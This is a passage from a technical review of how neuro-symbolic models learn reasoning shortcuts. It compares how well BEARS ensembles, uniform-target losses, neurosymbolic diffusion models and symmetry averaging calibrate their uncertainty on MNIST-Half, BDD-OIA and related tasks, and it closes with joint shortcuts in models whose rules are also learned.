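A normal distribution fitted around shortcut A therefore gives little weight to networks with shortcut B. A distribution wide enough to include them also includes many networks that get the sums wrong. The barrier may also explain why a small γ₁ fails in BEARS, since the diversity term has to act before the network settles.

An ordinary deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, so it can end up with networks on both sides of such a barrier. But networks with different weights can still learn the same concepts. For example, reordering the neurons inside a layer changes the weights without changing any output. According to Marconato and colleagues, an ordinary ensemble diversifies its networks without regard to the rules, whereas BEARS measures diversity directly in the concepts.

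### Lower confidence in misread digits

The 2024 experiments compared all these methods on the same tasks, with results averaged over five random seeds. They also included a probabilistic concept bottleneck, a single network that outputs a normal distribution for each concept instead of one score. With DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, the expected calibration errors were:

| Method | Concept ECE, seen pairs | Concept ECE, unseen pairs | Label ECE, seen pairs | Label ECE, unseen pairs |
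|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Concept accuracy was the same for every method, at 43% on seen pairs and 39% on unseen ones. BEARS changed only how confident the model was in its readings of the digits. The ordinary ensemble's error on unseen pairs varied far more between runs than that of DeepProbLog alone (±0.13, compared with ±0.01), probably because only some ensembles included a network that read the digits differently.

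BEARS had a similar effect on concepts in the other two systems. On seen pairs, the concept ECE fell from 0.71 to 0.38 with the semantic loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 with Logic Tensor Networks. The label ECE on unseen pairs improved less with the semantic loss, falling only from 0.95 to 0.75. That system computes the sum with a separate small network, so uncertainty about the digits doesn't necessarily carry over to the sum.

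Some overconfidence remains. If BEARS was certain of every 0 and 1, an ECE of 0.37 means it had an average confidence of about 0.65 in the digits it misread, which make up eight of the 14 digits in the seen pairs. Equal weight on all three readings would have given a confidence of 1/3 and, with a shortcut slightly ahead, an ECE of 0.19. Five networks of which three shared one shortcut would have a confidence of 0.6 and an ECE of 0.34 on seen pairs and 0.37 on unseen ones, close to the measured values. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf list diversity-trained ensembles among the methods that reach a uniform distribution over ambiguous concepts, but on this evidence BEARS gets only part of the way. (The ECE of 0.69 for DeepProbLog alone is higher than its accuracy can easily explain, so estimates of this kind are rough.)

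The labels became less well calibrated on the familiar pairs, where the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. BEARS got 99% of these sums right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.01 of the ECE. The rest is underconfidence, so average confidence must have been around 91%. For many uses, that is a minor drawback compared with the improvement on unseen pairs, where only 6% of the sums were right and average confidence fell from about 98% to at most 45%.

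### Evidence that the doubt falls on the right digits

A lower ECE doesn't show that a model can separate good concepts from bad ones. A model that gave every digit a confidence of 0.80, including the 0s it always reads correctly, would have an ECE of 0.80 − 0.43 = 0.37 on the seen pairs, the same as BEARS.

The entropy for each digit is better evidence. Marconato and colleagues report high uncertainty with BEARS for every digit except 0. A uniform loss of confidence would have raised the entropy for 0 too. The competing methods stayed largely overconfident about the ambiguous digits, and the Laplace approximation also had trouble keeping the entropy low for 0, especially with the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

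The high value for 1 looks like a mistake, since the training sums determine how to read a 1. But the paper's entropy measure groups results by the value that the model might report, not by the digit in the image. For each value, it takes the probability that the model assigns to it, computes the entropy of that yes-or-no question, and averages over all images. Shortcut B reads a 3 as a 1, so images of a 3 contribute to the entropy for "1". For an ideal model that gives the three readings equal weight, the two ways of grouping give these results on the seen pairs:

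| Digit | Entropy over images of this digit (bits) | Entropy of "is it this digit?" over all images (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Even an ideal model would have some entropy for "1", but the measure can't show whether BEARS was sure of actual 1s. The evidence is good for the 0s, because BEARS was confident about a digit it read correctly and much less confident about those it misread. The paper doesn't give the most direct measure, which is the chance that a correct concept has higher confidence than a wrong one.

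MNIST-EvenOdd can't test this ability because its training sums leave all ten digits ambiguous, so almost any loss of confidence helps. BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 0.81 to 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary ensemble. For Logic Tensor Networks, an ordinary ensemble reduced concept ECE from 0.64 to 0.32, and BEARS reduced it to 0.11. Label accuracy also rose, from 71% to 93% for DeepProbLog, although its label ECE worsened from 0.11 to 0.21. The single networks had not fully learned the task, so part of the gain may come from combining several imperfect ones.

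### Driving scenes

On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, BEARS again had the lowest concept ECE, but its advantage over the best single network was smaller.

| Method | Concept ECE | Concept F1 | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Dropout | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
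| BEARS | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

An error of 0.58 is still very large. The paper also gives much lower values for groups of concepts: 0.14 for those that matter for driving forward and stopping, 0.10 for right turns and 0.02 for left turns. These three groups contain all 21 concepts, and the average over all the concepts can't be higher than every group's average. The paper defines the overall figure as the average over single concepts, so the group figures must have been computed in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain. The group figures therefore shouldn't be compared with the overall one.

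It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from disagreement. On the digits, the researchers found that the entropy term made no real difference and set γ₂ to zero. On BDD-OIA, they set γ₁ to 0.1 and γ₂ to 1. Since the implementation scales both terms to a maximum of 1, the entropy term had ten times the weight of the diversity term. The entropy term makes each network less certain regardless of what the others have learned. The researchers report that the diversity term alone didn't explore the shortcuts well on this task, but they don't report results for an ensemble trained with the entropy term alone.

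The BDD-OIA results also don't show whether the model is uncertain about the right concepts, because ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The higher concept F1 shows that BEARS did more than lower its confidence, but the probabilistic bottleneck achieved the same F1 with one network.

### Choosing which objects to annotate

Marconato and colleagues also used BEARS in the Kandinsky experiment, where the concept entropy of DeepProbLog without BEARS had been no better than random choice at picking objects to annotate. Each example has three pictures, each with three objects, which are red, blue or yellow squares, circles or triangles. The first two pictures share a pattern, such as all objects having the same colour or all having different shapes, and the model has to decide whether the third picture follows it. The researchers cut out each object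 using a box around it, and the network classified the objects one at a time.

The rule does not involve any particular colour or shape, so permuting the three colours, permuting the three shapes, or exchanging the roles of colour and shape changes no label. This gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 one-to-one renamings, including the correct one. The ten red squares labelled at the start rule out all but eight, so the network may still confuse blue with yellow, for example. Labelling more red squares would not rule out any of these eight, but labelling one red circle and one blue circle would leave only the correct one.

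The objects to annotate came from a training set of 36,000 and were ranked by the joint entropy of their shape and colour. With BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 annotations, while DeepProbLog alone levelled off at about 75% with either way of choosing the objects. Label accuracy was high in all cases, so it wouldn't have shown this difference.

This is the paper's most practical result, but it doesn't prove that BEARS chose better objects. There are only nine combinations of colour and shape, so if they are about equally common, 50 random annotations almost certainly include all of them. Because the network classifies each object separately, only the correct remapping would then fit all the annotations. A lack of information about the concepts therefore can't explain why random labelling stopped improving at 75%. The network may have memorized the annotated objects and kept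 its old interpretation of the rest, or it may have had too few examples to generalize.

Either problem might also shrink simply because BEARS combines five networks. The concept labels also had different weights in the loss, 25 for DeepProbLog and 10 for BEARS. Separating the effect of the choice of objects from these other changes would require running BEARS with randomly chosen objects, which the experiment didn't include. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found with prototypes that how a model uses its labels can matter a great deal.

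### Costs and later versions

Training takes longer with BEARS, and its networks have to train one after another, whereas those of an ordinary ensemble can train at the same time. On MNIST-Half, one training step for the last of the five networks took 6.6 times as long as a step for DeepProbLog alone and 4.3 times as long as one for a network in an ordinary ensemble. Much of the extra time goes into retrieving the concept distributions of the earlier networks. Making a prediction requires running every network, but took about as long as with dropout and the Laplace approximation with 30 samples.

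Each network still has to compute label probabilities from the rules. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* that this becomes difficult for programs with very many concepts. They propose using a single network that represents dependence between concepts instead of several networks.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes a successor called bears*, which extends the ensemble to models that must also learn the rule. The first network learns both the concepts and the rule. The rule then stays fixed while the other networks are trained to learn different concepts that work with it. If the first network has learned a wrong rule, all the others use it too, so their disagreement can reveal only the shortcuts that this rule allows.

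Both papers from 2025 share authors with the BEARS paper, and no independent group seems to have repeated its full comparison.

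## Representing ambiguity inside one network

BEARS trains several networks because each one tends to settle on a single meaning for its concepts. One network could also divide its probability between two meanings, but most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this because they give each concept its own probability and multiply these to get the probability of a concept vector. Researchers call this the independence assumption. It makes the label probability much easier to compute and does no harm when the network should be certain, but it causes problems when the network should be uncertain.

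### Why separate outputs force a choice

In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, a network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is "same" or "different". Swapping the names 0 and 1 changes no label, so for an image of a 0 followed by a 1, a shortcut-aware model should give the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. A network with a separate output for each digit would then have to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being a 1. Multiplying these outputs gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of 0.25. Half of the probability goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which mean "same", so the network considers both labels equally likely.

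Let a be the probability that the first digit is a 1, and b the probability that the second is. Then

p(different) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

This equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Any doubt about the digits lowers the probability of the label:

| Confidence in each digit | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

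Training on labels therefore pushes the network towards certainty, and the labels don't determine which of the two readings it ends up with.

### When separate outputs are enough

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty such a network can express under any given rule. Their answer uses the logical notion of an implicant, a choice of values for some of the concepts that guarantees the label whatever the others are. In the driving task, "red light present" is an implicant of "stop". They prove that a network with separate outputs fits a label perfectly if and only if the concepts it is certain about form an implicant. The reason is that multiplication gives some probability to every combination of the values that the network leaves open, so all of those combinations must lead to the correct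 label.

For an image labelled "stop", the driving model must therefore be certain that there is a red light or certain that there is a pedestrian. It can have any level of uncertainty about the other, but it can't represent uncertainty about which of the two is there.

The same result describes how the perfect solutions lie relative to each other. If a network can represent any distribution over concept vectors, a mixture of two perfect solutions is always a third. With separate outputs, this holds only for rules that fix some concepts and ignore the rest. In digit addition, the solutions are isolated points, which is why a network can't move gradually from one reading to another without fitting the labels badly on the way. (This concerns the output probabilities. The network's weights have a more complicated geometry in any case.)

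In their 2025 paper on shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues extend the result from single labels to concept remappings. For each true concept vector, they define the confusion set as the vectors that the remappings turn it into. They call a model weakly aware if it can represent at least one mixture of all the remappings. They prove that a model with separate outputs can be weakly aware only if every confusion set consists of an implicant together with all combinations of the remaining concepts. For a 0 followed by a 1, the confusion set is (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both digits vary in it, so the network would have to give some probability to both values of each digit, and therefore also to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

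Their example of a task that does meet the condition has two concepts and a label equal to the first, so the labels don't show whether the model reports the second concept correctly or reversed. When the first concept is present, the confusion set is (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the network can be certain of the first concept and give the second any probability. To put a weight of 0.7 on the correct reading, it outputs 0.7 when the second concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent.

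A second theorem concerns complete awareness, the ability to represent every mixture of the remappings. A network with a separate output for each concept can do this if and only if each confusion set contains either one vector or two that differ in a single concept. It cannot when two concepts are open. Two outputs of 0.5 give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, but no pair of outputs gives 1/2 to (0, 0) and 1/2 to (1, 1).

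van Krieken and colleagues consider rules like the one in their example meaningless in practice, since the labels reveal some concepts completely and say nothing about the others. But "green light" is such a concept in the simple driving rule. A network with separate outputs could give "green light" a probability of 0.5 in every image without losing any label accuracy. It can't do this for a confusion between pedestrians and red lights.

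### What the objection gets right

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires used their traffic light task to reply to the 2024 paper, whose main example was also a traffic light. In the 2024 version, the only information is that the red and green lights are never on together. The loss is then lowest when the network is certain that one of the lights is off, although nothing indicates which. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires call this a truncated loss because it leaves out examples that break the rule.

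The detectors' success with the full set of examples doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to each image separately. The detectors still have to be certain about an image with one light on, but the labels now justify that certainty. The objection is correct that independence does no harm in such a task, and independence can even help. The single softmax failed there because it treats "only red" and "only green" as unrelated outputs, and nothing in its structure links either one to the appearance of a single light.

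In the same paper, van Krieken and colleagues agree that the programming language DeepProbLog can express any probability distribution by combining independent random choices with logical rules. They point out, however, that getting around the limits of independence this way requires adding random choices to the program. In the two-digit task, a fair coin could decide whether to flip both digits. If the detectors are certain of (0, 1), the coin turns this into an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the label stays "different" with probability 1. Standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that contain no such coins, and whoever adds one must already know which concepts can be swapped.

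### Training towards an even split

A network that can represent an even split doesn't necessarily learn one, because ordinary training amplifies whichever concept vector has an early lead. van Krieken and colleagues therefore replaced the usual loss with a uniform target. If k concept vectors are consistent with the label, the loss is

−(1/k) Σ ln(k × p(concept vector | image)), over the k consistent vectors

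It is zero when each of them has probability 1/k and positive otherwise.

They compared three kinds of network, each with both losses and 20 runs. The first has separate outputs and uses one classifier for both digits. The second, the joint network, has one softmax over the four pairs. The third, which is autoregressive, predicts the first digit and then uses the chosen value to predict the second.

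| Network and loss | Traffic lights: labels correct | Traffic lights: concepts correct | Traffic lights: concept ECE | Same or different: labels correct | Same or different: concepts correct | Same or different: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, usual | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.002 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 0.550 |
| Separate, uniform | 70.6% | 46.3% | 0.302 | 51.5% | 46.3% | 0.287 |
| Joint, usual | 99.9% | 69.3% | 0.297 | 99.7% | 53.6% | 0.450 |
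| Joint, uniform | 99.9% | 75.7% | 0.008 | 99.7% | 45.6% | 0.066 |
| Autoregressive, usual | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 45.0% | 0.550 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.150 | 99.9% | 51.0% | 0.102 |

On the ambiguous task, the usual loss made all three networks overconfident. The 45% concept accuracy is an average over nine runs that classified nearly every digit correctly and 11 that classified nearly every digit wrongly. The autoregressive network had the same average and wide spread between runs, so its ability to represent uncertainty made no difference. The uniform target reduced the ECE to 0.066 for the joint network and 0.102 for the autoregressive one, and both still predicted almost every label correctly.

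The network with separate outputs learned nothing from the uniform target. For the label "different", its loss is −½ ln(2a(1 − b)) − ½ ln(2(1 − a)b). For "same", it is −½ ln(2ab) − ½ ln(2(1 − a)(1 − b)). Both simplify to

−½ ln(4 × a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The label has dropped out of the formula, so the network gets the same instruction for every image, which is to output 0.5 twice. (An ECE of 0.287 is odd for such a network. With confidence near 0.5 and 46% of the digits correct, it should be about 0.04. The collapsed model on the odd-and-even task, which Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained with the same target, had 0.016.)

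The uniform target does harm on the traffic lights, where the labels do determine the concepts. It raised the autoregressive network's ECE from 0.09% to 14.98% and lowered concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%. Three combinations obey the rule, so the target assigns each a probability of one third, however legible the digits are.

The joint network can't identify which light is on, and its ECE of 0.008 on this task is low only by coincidence. A network that gives each of the three permitted combinations a probability of 1/3 has a confidence of 2/3 that any given light is off. Four of the six lights in those combinations are off, so this confidence is almost exactly right on average.

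No network in the table did well on both tasks with the same loss. The autoregressive network comes closest with the usual loss for traffic lights and the uniform target for the other task, but choosing between them requires knowing beforehand whether the labels leave the concepts ambiguous. It also needed a careful design, in which the part that predicts the second digit receives only a single number summarizing the first image. When the researchers gave that part the full features of both images, the network became overconfident in one permitted combination, as the joint network did.

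### Entropy bonuses and smoothing

Two simpler remedies don't require a list of consistent vectors for each label. The first rewards high entropy. The version described in Marconato and colleagues' survey averages the concept predictions over a batch of images and rewards the entropy of this average. This counteracts collapse, where a network uses only a few of its concept values, but does little about overconfidence. If a network is certain that half of the images show a 0 and certain that the other half show a 1, the average has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, even if every prediction is wrong.

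A bonus for entropy on each image reduces confidence, but a network with separate outputs must lose some label accuracy to gain that entropy, as the table of digit confidences shows. A network that can represent dependence between the digits can reach 1 bit of entropy without losing label accuracy. When the labels determine a concept only in combination with other images, either network may become too uncertain about it, for the same reason as with the uniform target.

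The second remedy, smoothing, prevents the network from being certain, for example by dividing its scores by a temperature or penalizing large scores. The true concept vector then always keeps some probability, which limits how large the concept loss can become. The survey criticizes smoothing because it excludes shortcuts that are certain of one vector but permits mixtures of several. This is a weakness if the goal is to remove shortcuts, but mixtures are desirable if the goal is shortcut awareness.

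Smoothing treats all concepts alike, so it can reduce accuracy on unambiguous concepts while barely helping with ambiguous ones. Suppose we cap every probability at 0.9. In the task with two digits, a joint network can still be confidently wrong by giving the swapped pair 0.9 and the correct one 0.1. In the traffic light task, only one combination breaks the rule, and the cap forces the network to give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.1 whenever both lights are on.

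There is also little evidence that either remedy works. According to the survey, entropy maximization did not remove all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA and has not been evaluated on the digit or shape tasks, and smoothing has not been evaluated on any of these tasks. The survey adds that strong smoothing conflicts with concept labels and with reconstruction, because both require the network to predict specific concepts confidently.

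### Revealing concepts one at a time

An autoregressive network can represent any dependence between concepts, but computing its label probability exactly is generally infeasible when there are many concepts. The calculation that makes rules manageable multiplies a separate probability for each concept. Van Krieken and colleagues designed neurosymbolic diffusion models to keep that calculation while still representing dependence. Their concept extractor is a masked diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate text.

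Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually masks a concept vector. At time t, each concept is masked with probability t, independently of the others, so the vector is complete at time 0 and fully masked at time 1. The network receives the image and the partly masked vector and outputs a separate probability distribution for each masked concept.

To generate a concept vector, the model starts with all concepts masked and reveals them step by step. Suppose a network receives images of a 0 and a 1 and has learned that such pairs are "different". With both digits masked, written (?, ?), it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each digit being a 1. The model reveals the first digit and draws, say, a 1. The network now receives (1, ?) along with the images and assigns a probability of 1 to the second digit being a 0. If the first draw had been a 0, the second digit would have become a 1.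 The model therefore produces (1, 0) half of the time and (0, 1) the other half.

Within each step, the network treats the hidden digits as independent. They become dependent across steps because the second step takes the outcome of the first as input. If the model revealed both digits in the same step, it would produce all four pairs equally often, as before. The model can reveal exactly one concept per step when there are few, but when there are many it reveals several at a time, which is faster but less exact.

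Training is harder than for text, because the data contain no concept vectors to mask. The model therefore supplies its own. It draws many candidates from its current predictions and keeps one that gives the correct label or comes closest. After masking part of this candidate, it computes a loss with three terms:

loss = average of [−(1/t) Σ ln p(hidden concept) − Σ ln p(correct label)] − entropy of the candidates

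The first term rewards the network for restoring the candidate's hidden concepts. The second is the usual label loss, except that the network can use the concepts that are still visible. (If the label has several parts, such as the four driving actions, each part has its own term.) The third rewards the model for drawing varied candidates, so that it covers all the concept vectors that fit.

The balance between these terms decides whether the model becomes uncertain. For one image in the task with two digits, we can compare a model that is certain of (0, 1) with one that splits its probability evenly:

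| Term | Certain of one pair | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | 0 | 0.69 |
| Label | 0 | 0.23 |
| Minus entropy | 0 | −0.69 |
| Total | 0 | 0.23 |

The label term is above zero for the even split because both digits are sometimes masked at once. The network then has only its two separate outputs of 0.5, and the label is a 50/50 guess. This happens with probability t², which averages one third, so the term is ⅓ × ln 2 = 0.23. With equal weights, the certain model would therefore have a lower loss, whether it is right or wrong.

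In the digit experiments, however, van Krieken and colleagues gave the entropy a weight of 1.6, the label a weight of 1 and the hidden concepts a weight of only 0.0000015. The total for the even split is then about −0.88, so uncertainty wins. They report that these weights were critical. A high entropy weight slowed training considerably, while a low one could leave the model badly calibrated. (One table in the paper swaps the descriptions of the label and concept weights, but the symbols make clear which is which.)

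They also had to approximate the entropy. The conditional version covers only concept vectors that fit the label, while the unconditional version covers all of them. To make a prediction, the model samples many concept vectors, applies the rule to each and outputs the most common label. Sampling lets it handle tasks where exact calculation is impractical. On maps with 900 squares, each with one of five travel weights, it found the route with the lowest total weight 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method.

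### Diffusion compared with BEARS

van Krieken and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST-Half, where three readings of the digits fit the training sums. They compared it with DeepProbLog and with BEARS, both trained without concept labels.

| Method | Concepts correct, seen pairs | Concept ECE, seen pairs | Concepts correct, unseen pairs | Concept ECE, unseen pairs | Labels correct, unseen pairs |
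|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 43% | 0.69 | 39% | 0.87 | 6% |
| BEARS | 43% | 0.37 | 39% | 0.38 | 6% |
| Diffusion, unconditional entropy | 79% | 0.38 | 57% | 0.33 | 11% |
| Diffusion, conditional entropy | 71% | 0.05 | 62% | 0.11 | 28% |

All four got at least 98% of the labels right on seen pairs. With the conditional entropy, the diffusion model was much better calibrated than BEARS, but with the unconditional entropy the two were similarly calibrated. The diffusion model needed one network, while BEARS needed five.

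The higher concept accuracy is surprising, because both shortcuts fit the training sums as well as the correct reading does. The labels therefore can't explain it. Something in the architecture or the training must favour the correct reading on this task, and it might not do so on another. The higher accuracy also affects the comparison of calibration, because it accounts for part of the low ECE. An accuracy of 71% with an ECE of 0.05 implies an average confidence between 0.66 and 0.76, somewhat above the 0.62 of a model that divides its probability equally among the three readings.

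The tuning may also have given the diffusion model an advantage. The researchers chose the entropy weight on validation data to balance calibration against accuracy. If they measured the calibration of concepts, which seems likely, they needed concept labels, whereas BEARS was tuned without them.

Representing dependence between digits can also lower accuracy on new combinations. In the training pairs of MNIST-Half, a 3 or a 4 always appears next to a 2, and the model learns such regularities along with the sums. When the researchers ignored these regularities by taking the most common value of each digit separately and adding the two, the share of correct sums on unseen pairs rose from 28% to 33% with the conditional entropy and from 11% to 44% with the unconditional entropy. On seen pairs, the same change lowered the share from 99% to 60% and 79%, respectively.

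On MNIST-EvenOdd, the diffusion model with conditional entropy had a concept ECE of 0.03 on seen pairs, compared with 0.29 for BEARS. The paper also lists an ECE of 0.11 on unseen pairs, but this value and its spread are identical to those for MNIST-Half, so the entry may be a copying error. On unseen pairs, the diffusion model got almost none of the sums right and BEARS got 2%.

On the real driving scenes in BDD-OIA, however, BEARS did better than the diffusion model on concepts, with a lower concept ECE (0.16 vs. 0.19) and a slightly higher concept F1 (0.19 vs. 0.185). The diffusion model was slightly better at predicting the actions, with an F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.61.

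These BDD-OIA figures correct earlier ones. Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code that computed the metrics for BEARS and rsbench, so they re-evaluated the original runs. The concept ECE on BDD-OIA fell from the published 0.84 to 0.39 for DeepProbLog alone, and from 0.58 to 0.16 with BEARS. DeepProbLog alone is therefore less overconfident about driving scenes than the 2024 paper suggested, and BEARS removes a larger share of the calibration error.

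### Averaging over the symmetries of a rule

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf proposed a method in June 2026 that leaves the trained network as it is and changes only its output. It applies the idea of the added coin to any rule with known symmetries. First, one lists all the reversible renamings of concepts that never change a label. These form a group G in the mathematical sense, since undoing a renaming or combining two of them gives another renaming of the same kind. Then one averages the network's output over all of them:

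p̄(c | image) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | image), over all renamings g in G

For two digits labelled "same" or "different", G contains two renamings, one that does nothing and one that swaps 0 and 1 in both places. If the network gives (0, 1) a probability of 0.98 and (1, 0) 0.02, averaging over the two renamings gives each 0.5. Each renaming only moves probability between vectors with the same label, so the label probabilities don't change. The average is no longer a product of separate probabilities, so it avoids the independence assumption.

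Averaging over a rule's symmetries can reveal ambiguity that comparing trained networks might miss. The symmetries of the simple driving rule include exchanging pedestrians with red lights and also reversing "green light", so averaging gives "green light" a probability of 0.5 even if no trained network happens to get green lights wrong.

The paper's title refers to homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps track of the different ways two objects can count as the same. The paper uses this theory to define a count of possible worlds that takes symmetry into account, and treats shortcuts as a consequence of leftover symmetry. The averaging method needs only ordinary group theory, and the paper notes that its finite results do too.

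The main test used single digits from 0 to 5 with three labels: one for 0, one shared by 1 and 2, and one shared by 3, 4 and 5. The labels identify only the 0. The names of 1 and 2 can be assigned in 2 ways and those of 3, 4 and 5 in 6 ways, so G contains 2 × 6 = 12 renamings.

| Method | Networks | Training epochs | Labels correct | ECE on ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
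| Symmetry averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Uniform target | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS, weak diversity | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| BEARS, strong diversity | 5 | 20 | 67.8% | 0.185 |

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Symmetry averaging and the uniform target are given the exact list of digits that can be confused, while BEARS and the diffusion model have to learn the ambiguity through training. The BEARS version also differs slightly from the original. Each image has only one digit, so the test doesn't involve dependence between concepts.

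Their odd-and-even task does involve it. On that task, the diffusion model had an ECE of 0.060, compared with 0.013 for symmetry averaging and 0.539 for the ordinary network. The diffusion model never learned the task in two of its 20 runs, and it failed in 12 when they trained it for only as long as the other methods.

Symmetry averaging depends on using the right symmetry group. Label accuracy falls if the group is too large but not if it is too small, so it can reveal only the first mistake. When the researchers included only the swap of 1 and 2, the ECE for those digits fell from 0.492 to 0.005 and label accuracy stayed the same, but the network remained overconfident about 3, 4 and 5.

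The method also can't represent shortcuts that merge concepts, such as the two in MNIST-Half, because its renamings must be reversible. The only reversible renaming that preserves the training sums there changes nothing, so averaging would leave an overconfident network as it was. Allowing exchanges between whole pairs of digits with the same sum would instead make (0, 1) interchangeable with (1, 0), which would make the model uncertain about the two digits that the training data do determine.

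## When the rule from concepts to answers is also learned

BEARS, diffusion models and symmetry averaging all use a rule that people wrote in advance. A concept bottleneck model has to learn its inference layer, so it loses the check that a fixed rule places on the extractor. Suppose a driving model reports "pedestrian" exactly when nobody is in the road. Under the fixed stop rule, the car would brake on empty roads, and its answers would not match the labels. A learned inference layer can instead learn to stop when "pedestrian" is absent, which cancels the extractor's mistake and makes every answer correct.

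An engineer who notices this mistake can easily repair it by reversing the name, but other pairs of mistakes can't be repaired this way.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* extends the definition of a reasoning shortcut to learned rules. Let α again be the remapping from true concept vectors to reported ones, let β be the rule the model has learned, and let β* be the correct rule. The pair fits the labels if

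β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data

A pair of learned concepts and rule that fits the labels has the intended meaning if each reported concept matches one true concept up to a reversible relabeling, and the rule undoes this relabeling and then applies β*. The reversed "pedestrian" passes this test. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that fits the labels but fails the test because of its concepts, its rule or both.

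In the paper's example, each input is two handwritten digits, and the label is whether their sum is odd. The training set contains pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit all of them by predicting 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, then subtracting the second value from the first.

| Pair | Reported values | Difference | Correct label |
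|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (even) |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |

The model has merged ten digits into two values and learned subtraction instead of addition. Its labels are wrong only when the first digit is even and the second is odd.

Learning the rule also creates many more shortcuts. Suppose there are only four digits, 0 to 3, every pair occurs in training, and one classifier reads each digit separately. With the correct rule fixed, the classifier must either keep the parity of every digit or flip it for every digit. Each digit then has two possible values, which gives 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 remappings. With a learned rule, the classifier only has to keep odd and even digits apart. If it reports every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, the labels determine the rule's answers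 for four of the 16 pairs of values. The other 12 pairs never occur, so the rule can give either answer for each of them, and this classifier works with 2¹² = 4,096 different rules. In total, 55,320 combinations of classifier and rule fit the training labels. Many of them behave identically until somebody corrects a concept by hand and gives the rule a pair of values it has never received.

(The paper's own figures for a small version of the task are 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. It gives the range of digits as 0 to 4, but its numbers fit the digits 0 to 3 if the model may also exchange the two digits.)

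### Remedies that stop working

The researchers trained several models without concept labels and processed each digit separately. Before scoring the concepts, they found the best one-to-one match between the reported values and the true ones, so that merely renaming the digits would not lower the score. With every pair of digits in the training data, a concept bottleneck model reached an F1 score of 0.90 on odd-or-even labels but only 0.09 on the digits. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, reached 0.99 on the labels and 0.43 on the digits. Two other systems that learned the rule had a collapse of 0.80, so they used only two of the ten digit values, as in the subtraction example.

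A model can sometimes learn both the concepts and the rule well. When the label was the full sum, the bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the digits and 1.00 on the rule, again without concept labels. The full sum leaves no joint shortcuts if the model reads each digit separately.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy for ordinary shortcuts, but they are not enough when the rule is also learned. The researchers trained the bottleneck model on the biased set of pairs from the table and tested it on pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. They also tried teaching the rule directly by giving the inference layer the true digits and the correct answer.

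| Concept labels | Examples of the rule | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the extractor reads the digits correctly, but training doesn't determine what the rule should do with an even digit followed by an odd one. If examples of the rule replace the concept labels, the inference layer may be right, but the extractor can still learn any of the ordinary shortcuts.

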